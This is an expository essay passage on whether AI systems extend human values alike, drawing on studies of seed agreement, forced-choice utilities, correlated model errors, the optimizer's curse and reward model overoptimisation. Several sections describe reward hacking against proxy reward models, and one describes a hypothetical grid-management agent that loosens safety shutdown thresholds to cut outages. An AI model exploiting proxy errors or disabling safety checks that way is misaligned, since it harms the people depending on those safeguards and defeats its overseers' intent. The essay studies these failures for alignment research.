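The divergence is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. If one model gives two words 50% each and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If the other gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. Fehlauer and colleagues define convergence as the negative of the average divergence over contexts and pairs of seeds, so a higher value means the models agree more.

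Convergence went through four phases during training. Until about step 16, every copy gave all words nearly equal probability. Between steps 16 and 256, the copies became much more alike as they learned how common each word is, but they still ignored context. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they became much less alike as each began to use context differently. After that, they slowly became more alike again.

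The copies' predictions kept improving throughout, even while the copies were diverging, so better prediction does not by itself mean more agreement. The copies agreed closely around step 256, when they had learned very little.

In the last phase, larger models became alike again faster than smaller ones. The smallest models hardly did so, and finished about as far apart as they had been before training. So the claim that larger copies agree more holds within this range of sizes.

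The agreement was uneven, though. Copies agreed well where the next word was a common one or a function word such as "the" or "of", but much less where it was a noun, verb or adjective. On rare words, they ended further apart than they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues also sorted the words by how much probability the trained models gave them. Agreement was strong where the next word was almost certain, but elsewhere it was similar however probable the word was.

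Average agreement on ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to agreement about unprecedented options. Function words make up much of ordinary text, and predicting them takes little judgment. A judgment about a way of living that nobody has tried would depend on combinations of content words that rarely or never appear in the training text. Fehlauer and colleagues sorted contexts by the next word, not by how unusual the situation was, so their result is only indirect evidence about such cases, but it gives no reason to expect agreement on ordinary text to carry over to them.

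Most of these copies are the 45 new Pythia models that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained for *PolyPythias* (2025), with nine seeds at each of the five sizes. They measured how often copies chose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when accuracy was only starting to improve. It then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. With four equally common answers, a κ of 0.5 means two copies choose the same one 62.5% of the time.

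Average accuracy was nearly the same for all seeds of a given size, except for two of the largest models, which had sudden jumps in training error. One of the two is among the five seeds Fehlauer and colleagues used, so the trend towards agreement at that size may be slightly stronger than they measured.

Models that agree on the next word may still disagree on preferences. The T5 reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed no more often at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million.

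### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

The best-known evidence on models from different developers comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders because models often favour whichever option comes first.

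The researchers then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. They assumed that a model's utility for an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. A computer adjusts all the means and variances until the formula fits the observed choices as well as possible. The fit was better for more capable models, which also had fewer cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x.

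Mazeika and colleagues compared models by the cosine similarity of their lists of 500 mean utilities, which is 1 if the lists are proportional. Similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even between models from different families. They suspect that the cause is overlap in pretraining data.

Part of the rise in agreement could come from weaker models answering less consistently. Suppose two models have the same underlying utilities, but half of the variation in each fitted list is noise. The correlation between the lists will be about 0.5. If only a tenth of the variation is noise, the correlation will be about 0.9, even though the underlying utilities are no more alike than before. A weak model may also have no settled preferences, in which case the rise is real but is better described as preferences appearing than as preferences converging.

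### Whether forced choices measure values

Mazeika and colleagues also reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued lives in some countries far above lives in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but chose "No preference" for every pair of countries on a five-point scale.

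They didn't fit utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had, so this is not an exact replication. It is also unclear which scale is closer to the truth. A model that has learned to say that all lives are equal will say so whenever it can, but might still favour some lives when it has to act. Mazeika and colleagues themselves noted that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright.

Khan and colleagues also tested five models on survey questions, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which revisits the claims in *Utility Engineering*, likewise finds that models rank countries differently in different deployment settings.

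None of this directly refutes the finding that capable models have similar utilities. Random sensitivity to wording would make models look less alike. But if the format pushes all capable models the same way, some of their similarity comes from the format, and that part would be weak evidence of how they would treat an option they met during a real task.

### Newer models on moral questions

Work from 2026 mostly finds that frontier models agree closely. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) put 3,000 everyday dilemmas to ten of them, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models. However, the average results of 47 human participants also correlated with the models' results at 0.99. People disagree about many things, so a measure that shows almost no difference between them and ten AI systems is probably too coarse to detect the differences that matter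 here. The values that models declared in a questionnaire also correlated only weakly with their choices, at 0.32, compared with 0.41 for people.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) collected 29,134 choices between pairs of acts from ten models by nine providers. Acts related to sanctity had the lowest average rating in all ten models, and acts related to authority had the highest in eight. The models disagreed about care for others, which ranked fourth of five in eight models but second in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ratings were close together. By the usual formula for such ratings, an act with the average authority rating would win only about 57% of its comparisons with an act at the average sanctity rating.

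Frontier models may even agree with each other more than people do. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), they gave the same moral label to 91.2% of cases on average, compared with 88.1% for human annotators. Their agreement with the human majority was slightly lower, at 88.3% to 88.9% for the three best models. The paper also reports that people and models based their labels on different moral grounds. We would expect this if several ways of judging fit the same familiar cases, and those ways might give different answers on new cases.

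### Requests that set two values against each other

Agreement seems much weaker when researchers look for conflicts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and had language models write requests in which two of these values conflict. For example, when one request concerned charging different prices in regions with different incomes, one reply emphasised fairness to poorer customers and another emphasised the market.

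Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Claude 4 Opus scored every reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement on that request. They counted 1.5 or more as high. Disagreement is 1.5 if, for example, half the replies score 2 and the other half score 5 on that value.

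Of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and over 70,000 produced it across most of the models. The first figure is less striking given that twelve models form 66 pairs and a disagreement in any one of them counted. The requests were also designed to be difficult, and many came from a simulated user with strong preconceptions, so these figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use.

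Giving models a shared document doesn't remove disagreement between them. OpenAI trains its models to follow its published model spec, yet the five tested disagreed strongly on 26,295 requests, even after the researchers had removed some similar ones. In some cases, two principles in the spec contradicted each other. In others, the wording was open to interpretation. The three frontier models that judged whether replies complied with the spec also interpreted the wording differently, and any two of them gave the same verdict only 68% to 77% of the time.

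The twelve models differ in size, data and training, so their disagreements are not due to a random seed. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether disagreement falls as models improve, so their results are compatible with a rising trend in similarity. The results do show how much disagreement remained in 2025.

Overall similarity can be high despite such disagreements. Models A and B from the earlier example differ only in how they divide value between making a discovery and feeling that one has made it. Suppose that 495 of 500 outcomes are familiar and get the same score from both models, either 2 or −2. The other five are like the simulation and score 7 in Model A and 1 in Model B. The cosine similarity of the two models' scores is still 0.96. Adding more familiar outcomes would raise it further without bringing the models any closer on the simulation.

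### Shared mistakes

On questions that people have already answered, more agreement between models can be a sign that they are getting closer to human judgment. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that larger models come closer to human preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Two models that are each within a distance d of the average human judgment are at most 2d apart, so models that keep getting closer to that average must eventually get closer to each other. But for an option that nobody has judged, there is no human average to approach.

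Models can also converge on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if errors were random. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if errors were random.

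More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the researchers' statistical fit to the smaller leaderboard, two average models from different companies pick the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong. This rises to about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Some of this agreement may be an artefact of the tests. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. Good models also get the easy questions right, so the ones they miss may be those with one very plausible wrong option.

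Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed part of this problem. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy:

κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement in κₚ comes from the probabilities that the models gave to each option, but the calculation is easier to follow using only the option each model chose. On questions with four options, two independent models with 80% accuracy would both be right 64% of the time and make the same mistake 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 80% of questions, κₚ is 0.42. For two models with 50% accuracy, the expected agreement is only 33.3%, so agreeing on 80% of questions gives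 a κₚ of 0.70.

Across 130 models, κₚ between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

This matters for developers who use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

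Forecasting is closer to the problem of unprecedented options, because the answer is unknown when the question is asked and only becomes known later. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions that had since been settled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

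But the method produces much of that correlation. Spiro subtracts the outcome, which is 0 or 1, from each forecast, so every model's error contains the same outcome. If half the events happen and two models make unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86. All three models also overestimated how often the events would happen, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

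### Agreement without independent evidence

Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If a second, equally accurate model makes its errors independently and gives the same answer, the chance that the answer is right rises to 94%. If the second model always repeats the first, the chance stays at 80%, however many such models we add. If it repeats the first in 60% of cases and judges independently in the rest, agreement raises the chance to 84%.

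Language models from different companies may give the same answers for several reasons. They learn from largely the same public text, so a mistake or prejudice common in that text can end up in all of them. The text also covers some ways of living far more than others, and this imbalance affects every model.

Companies also use similar methods to fine-tune their models on human ratings, and raters at different companies may reward the same confident tone or cautious neutrality. If several companies train their models not to rank human lives, the models will agree that they have no preference between countries. That agreement would reflect the training and would not be evidence of how the models weigh lives when they act.

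Finally, developers increasingly use language models to write and label training data, so one model's answers can become another's training labels. Kim and colleagues found a model from Google and one from a company called Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. Training on shared outputs could produce such a match, but so could a common origin or a mistake in the leaderboard's records.

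Agreement from any of these sources would still count against the prediction that AI systems will extend human values differently. But as with the reward models, it would not show that the systems extend those values well.

### The sizes tested

The comparisons of Pythia copies stop at 410 million parameters. Llama 3.1, one of the models that Khan and colleagues tested, has 405 billion, nearly a thousand times as many. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with different seeds, but those copies were not public. Between those sizes, the trend that Fehlauer and colleagues found could continue until copies hardly differ, or it could level off while copies still disagree about rare cases.

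The comparisons between developers include much stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though these are no longer the strongest in late 2026. These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of size, because the models differ in almost every other way too. The leaderboard studies used multiple-choice questions with known answers, and a trend on those questions may not hold for judgments about what is worth wanting.

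The strongest models also go through long reinforcement learning after pretraining, which the Pythia models never had. This could make copies more alike by rewarding the same behaviour in all of them, or less alike if small early differences affect which strategies each copy tries and gets rewarded for. To find out, a developer would have to train a frontier model from scratch at least twice, changing only the seed. Comparing successive releases from one company wouldn't be enough, because their data and methods also differ.

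## What changes when a learned value is used to choose among options

Most of the agreement figures so far come from models tested on inputs that researchers supplied. In ordinary use, a classifier also labels photographs that people supply, so its users mainly care about its average error. A system that chooses by learned values compares many options and takes the one with the highest score. Its error on that option matters far more than its average error, and it is more likely to choose options that it overrates.

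Suppose Models C and D fit the same feedback equally well, and each model's ordinary scores follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The models give identical scores to 999 options in every 1,000, but Model C gives the remaining one a score of 10, whatever Model D gives it. Someone who compares the models on a few random options will almost certainly see no difference. But if they use Model C to choose the highest-scoring of n random options, they will choose one with the inflated score whenever there is one. The chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for 10 options and 63% for 1,000.

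### The highest estimate is usually too high

Errors don't have to be this large to affect a choice. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that if we choose the option with the highest estimate, we should expect it to be worth less than its estimate on average, even when each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has an independent standard normal error. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average. The same calculation gives 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100, and 3.24 for 1,000. The average grows slowly because large normal errors are rare.

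The overrating does no harm in this example because every option is equally good. It also shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the errors then have less influence on which option is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed the shrinkage in a correction to their figures.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value we would expect without it. If true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and an estimate's error has variance s², the adjusted estimate is the original divided by 1 + s². A familiar option with an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25 falls to 1.6. An unprecedented option with an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 4 falls to 0.6, so the familiar option now ranks higher. But a developer needs to know the error variance for unprecedented options, and can't learn it from held-out data.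 If every option has the same error variance, the adjustment removes the expected disappointment without changing the choice.

### Two models with a correlation of 0.9

Models that fit equally well may differ a little on every option instead of a lot on a few. Suppose the scores of Models C and D are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. Model D's score for an option is then 0.9 times Model C's score, plus an independent remainder with a standard deviation of 0.44.

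On a random option, neither model tends to score higher than the other. But if we pick the best of 1,000 options by Model C's scores, the option we pick scores an average of 3.24 under Model C and 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 under Model D. If we picked by Model D's scores instead, the average under Model D would be 3.24. So if Model D matched what people want, picking by Model C's scores would make the result 0.32 lower on average, a loss of 10% of what the search could have gained.

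The loss stays at 10% however many options Model C searches. Model D's average score for Model C's pick also keeps rising with more options, from 1.38 with 10 to 2.92 with 1,000. High agreement therefore limits the loss here, even if the models often choose different options. The T5 reward models behaved similarly, often picking different answers but still scoring each other's picks highly.

This reassuring result assumes that the models are as closely related at extreme scores as at ordinary ones. In the earlier example, where Model C gives one option in 1,000 a score of 10, the correlation between the models is 0.95, which is higher than 0.9, but the search has a very different outcome.

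| Options searched | Chance that one has the inflated score | Model D's average score for Model C's pick | The same average if scores were jointly normal with equal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 2.39 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 3.67 |

When there are 10,000 options, the one Model C picks is no better than a random one by Model D's standard. A developer who had only tested searches of up to 100 options would have little warning of this.

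### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the general form of this problem. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Kwa et al. write an option's score as its true value V plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

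A very high score usually means that the value and the error are both fairly high if the error is light-tailed, but that the error alone is enormous if it is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average value of the options scoring above a threshold returns to the average across all options as the threshold rises. This outcome is "catastrophic" in the sense that the search achieves nothing, not that it leads to a disaster. If the independent error has a light enough tail and the possible values have no upper limit, the average value instead keeps rising without limit.

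Developers usually try to limit the effect of reward errors by penalising a policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from its starting model. This discourages the policy from doing things that the starting model would never do. But when the errors are heavy-tailed, extreme scores are common enough that the policy can obtain them occasionally with very little penalty.

Kwa and colleagues give an example using a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve but has heavy tails. If a policy copies the starting model except that 2.5% of its answers have an error above 100, its average score rises by about 3.8, at a divergence of 0.23. If instead 0.063% of its answers have an error above 10,000, the average score rises by about 9.5, at a divergence of 0.012. The average score can therefore grow without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Nearly all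 the answers are still those of the starting model, so their true quality need not improve.

Real reward models may not have such errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for text from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a divergence from the chat model of more than 13. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes widely used open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, and its experiments had to add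 heavy tails artificially. However, scores on familiar prompts are weak evidence about unprecedented options.

Light tails also aren't enough if the size of the error depends on the true value. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Options worth between −1 and 1 have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, and other options have none. The estimates are correct on average at every true value. Yet nearly all options with extremely high scores are worth no more than 1, because large errors on mediocre options are much more common than extremely good options. Learned values could go wrong this way if they were accurate for the best familiar options and unreliable for strange, mediocre ones.

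### Measurements of overoptimisation

The standard experiment comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, as the truth. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learned from its choices between answers. The researchers then optimised answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, the gold score gained

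R = d(α − βd) when the proxy picked the best of n answers, and R = d(α − β·log d) under reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less.

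Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they reduce the benefit of a search but never make it harmful. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, a proxy may keep rewarding longer answers after the added length has stopped improving them.

Overoptimisation also occurs in training methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to several such methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation in reinforcement learning, direct training on preferences and best-of-n selection.

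In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tested best-of-n selection with up to 12,600 answers per prompt. They trained small proxies with four seeds for each amount of data and label noise. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell. They call this pattern "inevitable", which is too strong for selection in general. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true score changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger, so it may also rise throughout or fall throughout.

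One remedy is to choose an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only about the 5% of answers it scored highest, this raised the true score by 10% compared with taking the top answer, when there were about 50 or more candidates. But deciding how strongly to favor higher-scoring answers required a sample of true scores.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much proxy reward models improve with more preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. Each proxy learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and then chose among up to 8,192 answers to prompts it had not seen in training. The highest score it reached on the gold model grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going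 from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues explain this with a model in which every option has an independent, normally distributed value. If σ is the standard deviation of those values, K is the divergence from the starting policy, and p is the share of options relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

More search raises K, but this helps only until the second term becomes the smaller of the two. In this model, an option that appears in no comparison has an expected value equal to the average, so the data give no reason to choose it. Real proxies can generalise between similar options, as these proxies did on new prompts. But for an option that resembles nothing in the data, the independent model may be more accurate.

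### How much search a system does

A language model trained with a reward model need not search for high scores when people use it. It usually answers without running the reward model, and it may never have learned to represent the score as a goal. Reinforcement learning is still a search, and it can find answers that the reward model overrates, as when the T5 policies learned to write lists. But this search covers only the answers that the policy produces to the training prompts, which may include few unprecedented options.

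The worry about small differences in value applies better to a planner that generates thousands of plans and uses a learned value function to pick one. It is strongest for a perfect maximiser. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy analyse this kind of system in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). Their agent knows how its environment works and always chooses the policy with the highest expected score under a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In their example, an agent managing software for a power grid is rewarded for reducing outages. Protective shutdowns cause most of the outages, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger those shutdowns.

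Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. The bound is a few bits or more, divided by the highest chance that any one outcome will be attainable. Suppose that optimising an unrelated objective would yield a value of about 0.01, that the designers require 0.5, and that no outcome has more than a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The bound is then about 2.3 billion bits, which would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons at one bit each.

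The proof assumes that outcomes fall into groups whose values are independent of each other. If values explain one another, as de Font-Reaulx argues, a system could learn about one group from another and need much less information. The text used in pretraining would also count towards the information the system has. So the theorem doesn't show that a system built on a language model would lack the required information, even if it were a perfect maximiser.

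Weaker search can be useful even with a poor objective. Marklund and colleagues prove that an objective can contain arbitrarily little information and still improve on an uninformed starting policy, provided that policy leaves room for improvement and the agent stays close enough to it. Many AI systems are already restricted in this way, by the divergence penalty or a limit on training time. If errors are normal with standard deviation s under the starting policy, the inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' bound also limits the agent's average error to s·√(2K), which is one standard deviation at K = 0.5.

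The penalty may do little more than shorten the search. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this could depend on their settings. The penalty protects people mostly by keeping the policy away from actions the starting model would rarely take. That is reassuring for a chatbot, but less useful if developers want the system to choose among unprecedented options.

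A system can also decline to act on a suspicious score, or ask a person first. If Model C rejected every score above 5, it would avoid every option it wrongly scores 10 and almost never reject an ordinary one, since a standard normal score exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million cases. The rule would fail if the inflated score were 4, which is still high enough to be the top score in most searches of 1,000 options. The rule would also reject an unprecedented option that really was worth 10.

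## Value judgments with no stress test and no known answer

A developer needs a standard to judge whether Model C's score of 10 overrates an option. The researchers who tested classifiers had one, but there may be no agreed answer for an unprecedented option. What the developer can do then depends on why the answer is missing.

### Why an answer may be missing

Sometimes people know the answer but the training data leave it out. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with an AI alignment researcher, gives an example from CoinRun, a simple platform game. In training, the coin that ended each level was always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agents ignored it and ran to the right. Anyone watching could see the failure, and adding levels with the coin in other places would help correct it. The classifier benchmarks are similar,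 because their designers knew the correct answers even though the classifiers had not learned them in training.

In other cases nobody knows the answer yet, but experts could work it out or it will become clear with time. One example is whether a new drug makes people depressed. But waiting doesn't help if the choice is irreversible, and it can also change the people making the judgment. People who have spent ten years in a simulation may approve of it because living in it changed them.

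An answer may also depend on what people would conclude if they thought for longer. Armstrong's example is the claim that "all men are created equal", which was not meant as a case for votes for women when it was written. Later generations moved fairly directly from that claim to the view that women should vote. No survey in 1776 would have found that view, although it arguably followed from things people already believed.

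Finally, a question about someone's values may have no answer. Armstrong points out that the old concept of temperature has since split into two, a physical quantity defined by energy and entropy, and how hot something feels. The thin gas of the upper atmosphere can be above 1,000 °C but would not feel hot, and the old concept doesn't determine whether it is hot. Armstrong thinks the question of how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth similarly has no answer for anyone who hasn't worked out a view on it.

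A single unprecedented option can raise questions of all these kinds. The table takes the simulation that always produces the feeling of discovery.

| Question about the simulation | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|
| May a company force people into it? | People already agree that it may not |
| Does it damage memory? | A medical trial, or waiting |
| Would a scientist who enjoys the feeling still want it after careful thought? | The scientist's reflection |
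| How many hours of the feeling are worth one real discovery? | Possibly nowhere |

Some judgments about unprecedented options have known answers. The difficult ones are mostly about trade-offs, and people disagree about whether those have answers that people could find by reflecting, or no answers.

### What disagreement and agreement can show

Disagreement between models can show that they make errors even when no one knows the right answers. If a question has exactly one right answer, two models that answer it differently can't both be right. If they disagree on a share D of such questions, their error rates add up to at least D, so their average error rate is at least D/2. Two runs of ResNet-50 gave different answers on about half of the ObjectNet pictures. A researcher without any labels could have concluded that the runs were wrong on at least about a quarter of the pictures, on average.

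The same reasoning applies to scores. Model A rates the simulation at 7 and Model B rates it at 1, so at least one of them is 3 or more away from any single correct value. The disagreement doesn't show which one, and a majority of models wouldn't either, since models can share an error.

Agreement between models doesn't limit how often they are wrong, since two models that agree on everything could both be wrong every time. To treat agreement as evidence that the models are right, a developer would need to know how often they make the same mistakes, and measuring that requires similar questions with known answers. Questions about familiar options have known answers, but models that fit the data equally well all do well on those, which leaves few errors to compare.

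Developers could train several copies of a model with different seeds and, without any labels, measure how much the copies diverge on unprecedented options. This would test whether AI systems extend values differently, but not how well any of them does so. Disagreement between the copies sets a lower bound on error only if the question has a right answer.

### Inferring values from everything a person does

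More data about people might seem the obvious way to get a standard. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't supply one. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, or policy:

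π = p(R).

For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy. The simplest such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. A record of what someone does in every situation therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

This problem is worse than the ambiguity between two goods that always occur together. In the two-weight model, one labelled case of (1, 0) determined both weights, but only because we assumed the label was correct. Suppose a scientist is offered the simulation and enters it. The scientist may value the feeling of discovery most and have chosen well, or may value discovery most and have given in to temptation. The choice fits both accounts even though it separates the two goods.

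A preference for simple explanations doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Three absurd accounts of the scientist are all very short once the policy is given:

- The scientist wants nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The scientist wants exactly what they do in every situation, and plans perfectly.
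- The scientist wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst action.

A realistic account of the planner is longer because it has to describe each bias correctly, including details such as how the bias varies between goods. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

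Simplicity cannot even tell a realistic reward function from its negative. Define the reversed planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

The argument has gaps. Program length depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense the paper defines. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are more complex than absurd ones, and they support this with examples. People also routinely work out what others want, from which Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a few of these assumptions would allow a system to learn the rest from data.

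Language models may have learned many such assumptions already, because people constantly write about each other's regrets, temptations and blunders. But writing is also behaviour, so a developer still has to assume that what people write is a good guide to what they value. Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes the cruder assumption that mistakes are random noise. If people consistently pick flattering answers, the reward model learns that they value flattery.

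Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which the developer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano finds that even this version is unsolved. Making the model more accurate doesn't help, because a perfectly accurate model would only imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, a system must identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano thinks a simple account of mistakes can work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

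Christiano's table would even contain what the person would say after years of reading and argument. But it would have a separate entry for each order in which they might encounter the arguments, and some of those entries could conflict. The table doesn't specify which entries count as the result of good reflection, so someone would have to decide.

### Whether there is a standard to find

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes several views about what AI systems should be aligned with, and these views differ on what could make an extrapolation correct.

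On a realist view, the basic moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes. An unprecedented option could then have a definite value that no human knows, and every person and every model could be wrong about it. Human feedback would be evidence about that value, just as eyewitness reports are evidence about a crime.

According to ideal-reflection views, an AI system should follow what people would prefer if they had full information and reasoned well. This allows people's present judgments to be mistaken while still basing the standard on human preferences. The weakness, which also appears in Christiano's table, is that different courses of reflection may lead to different preferences.

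According to constructivism, moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. In a simple version, a person reflects with full information until their judgments are stable. Constructivists can accept that a different evolutionary history would have produced different moral facts, but realists can't accept this about basic moral facts.

Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on all three uses of human judgment. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill to cause that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have good grounds for it. According to a debunking argument, natural selection is like the pill because it favored values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some versions target all moral beliefs, while others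 target only some, such as the beliefs that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or that humans matter more than other animals.

If an argument of this kind succeeds, some human feedback is poor evidence even when it is unanimous. Dale and Saad imagine that people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors. Raters would then agree that a digital mind's suffering hardly counts, and reward models from every seed would learn this judgment, though nobody would have good grounds for it.

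Debunking arguments are controversial. One objection is that similar reasoning would undermine many beliefs that have nothing to do with morality. Some philosophers respond to them by giving up realism for constructivism, since selection can't have led us away from moral facts that our own attitudes create. Dale and Saad reply that this offers less protection than it seems to. A person may believe that wasting food is always wrong, but the constructivist's own procedure might eliminate that belief once the person learned how it evolved.

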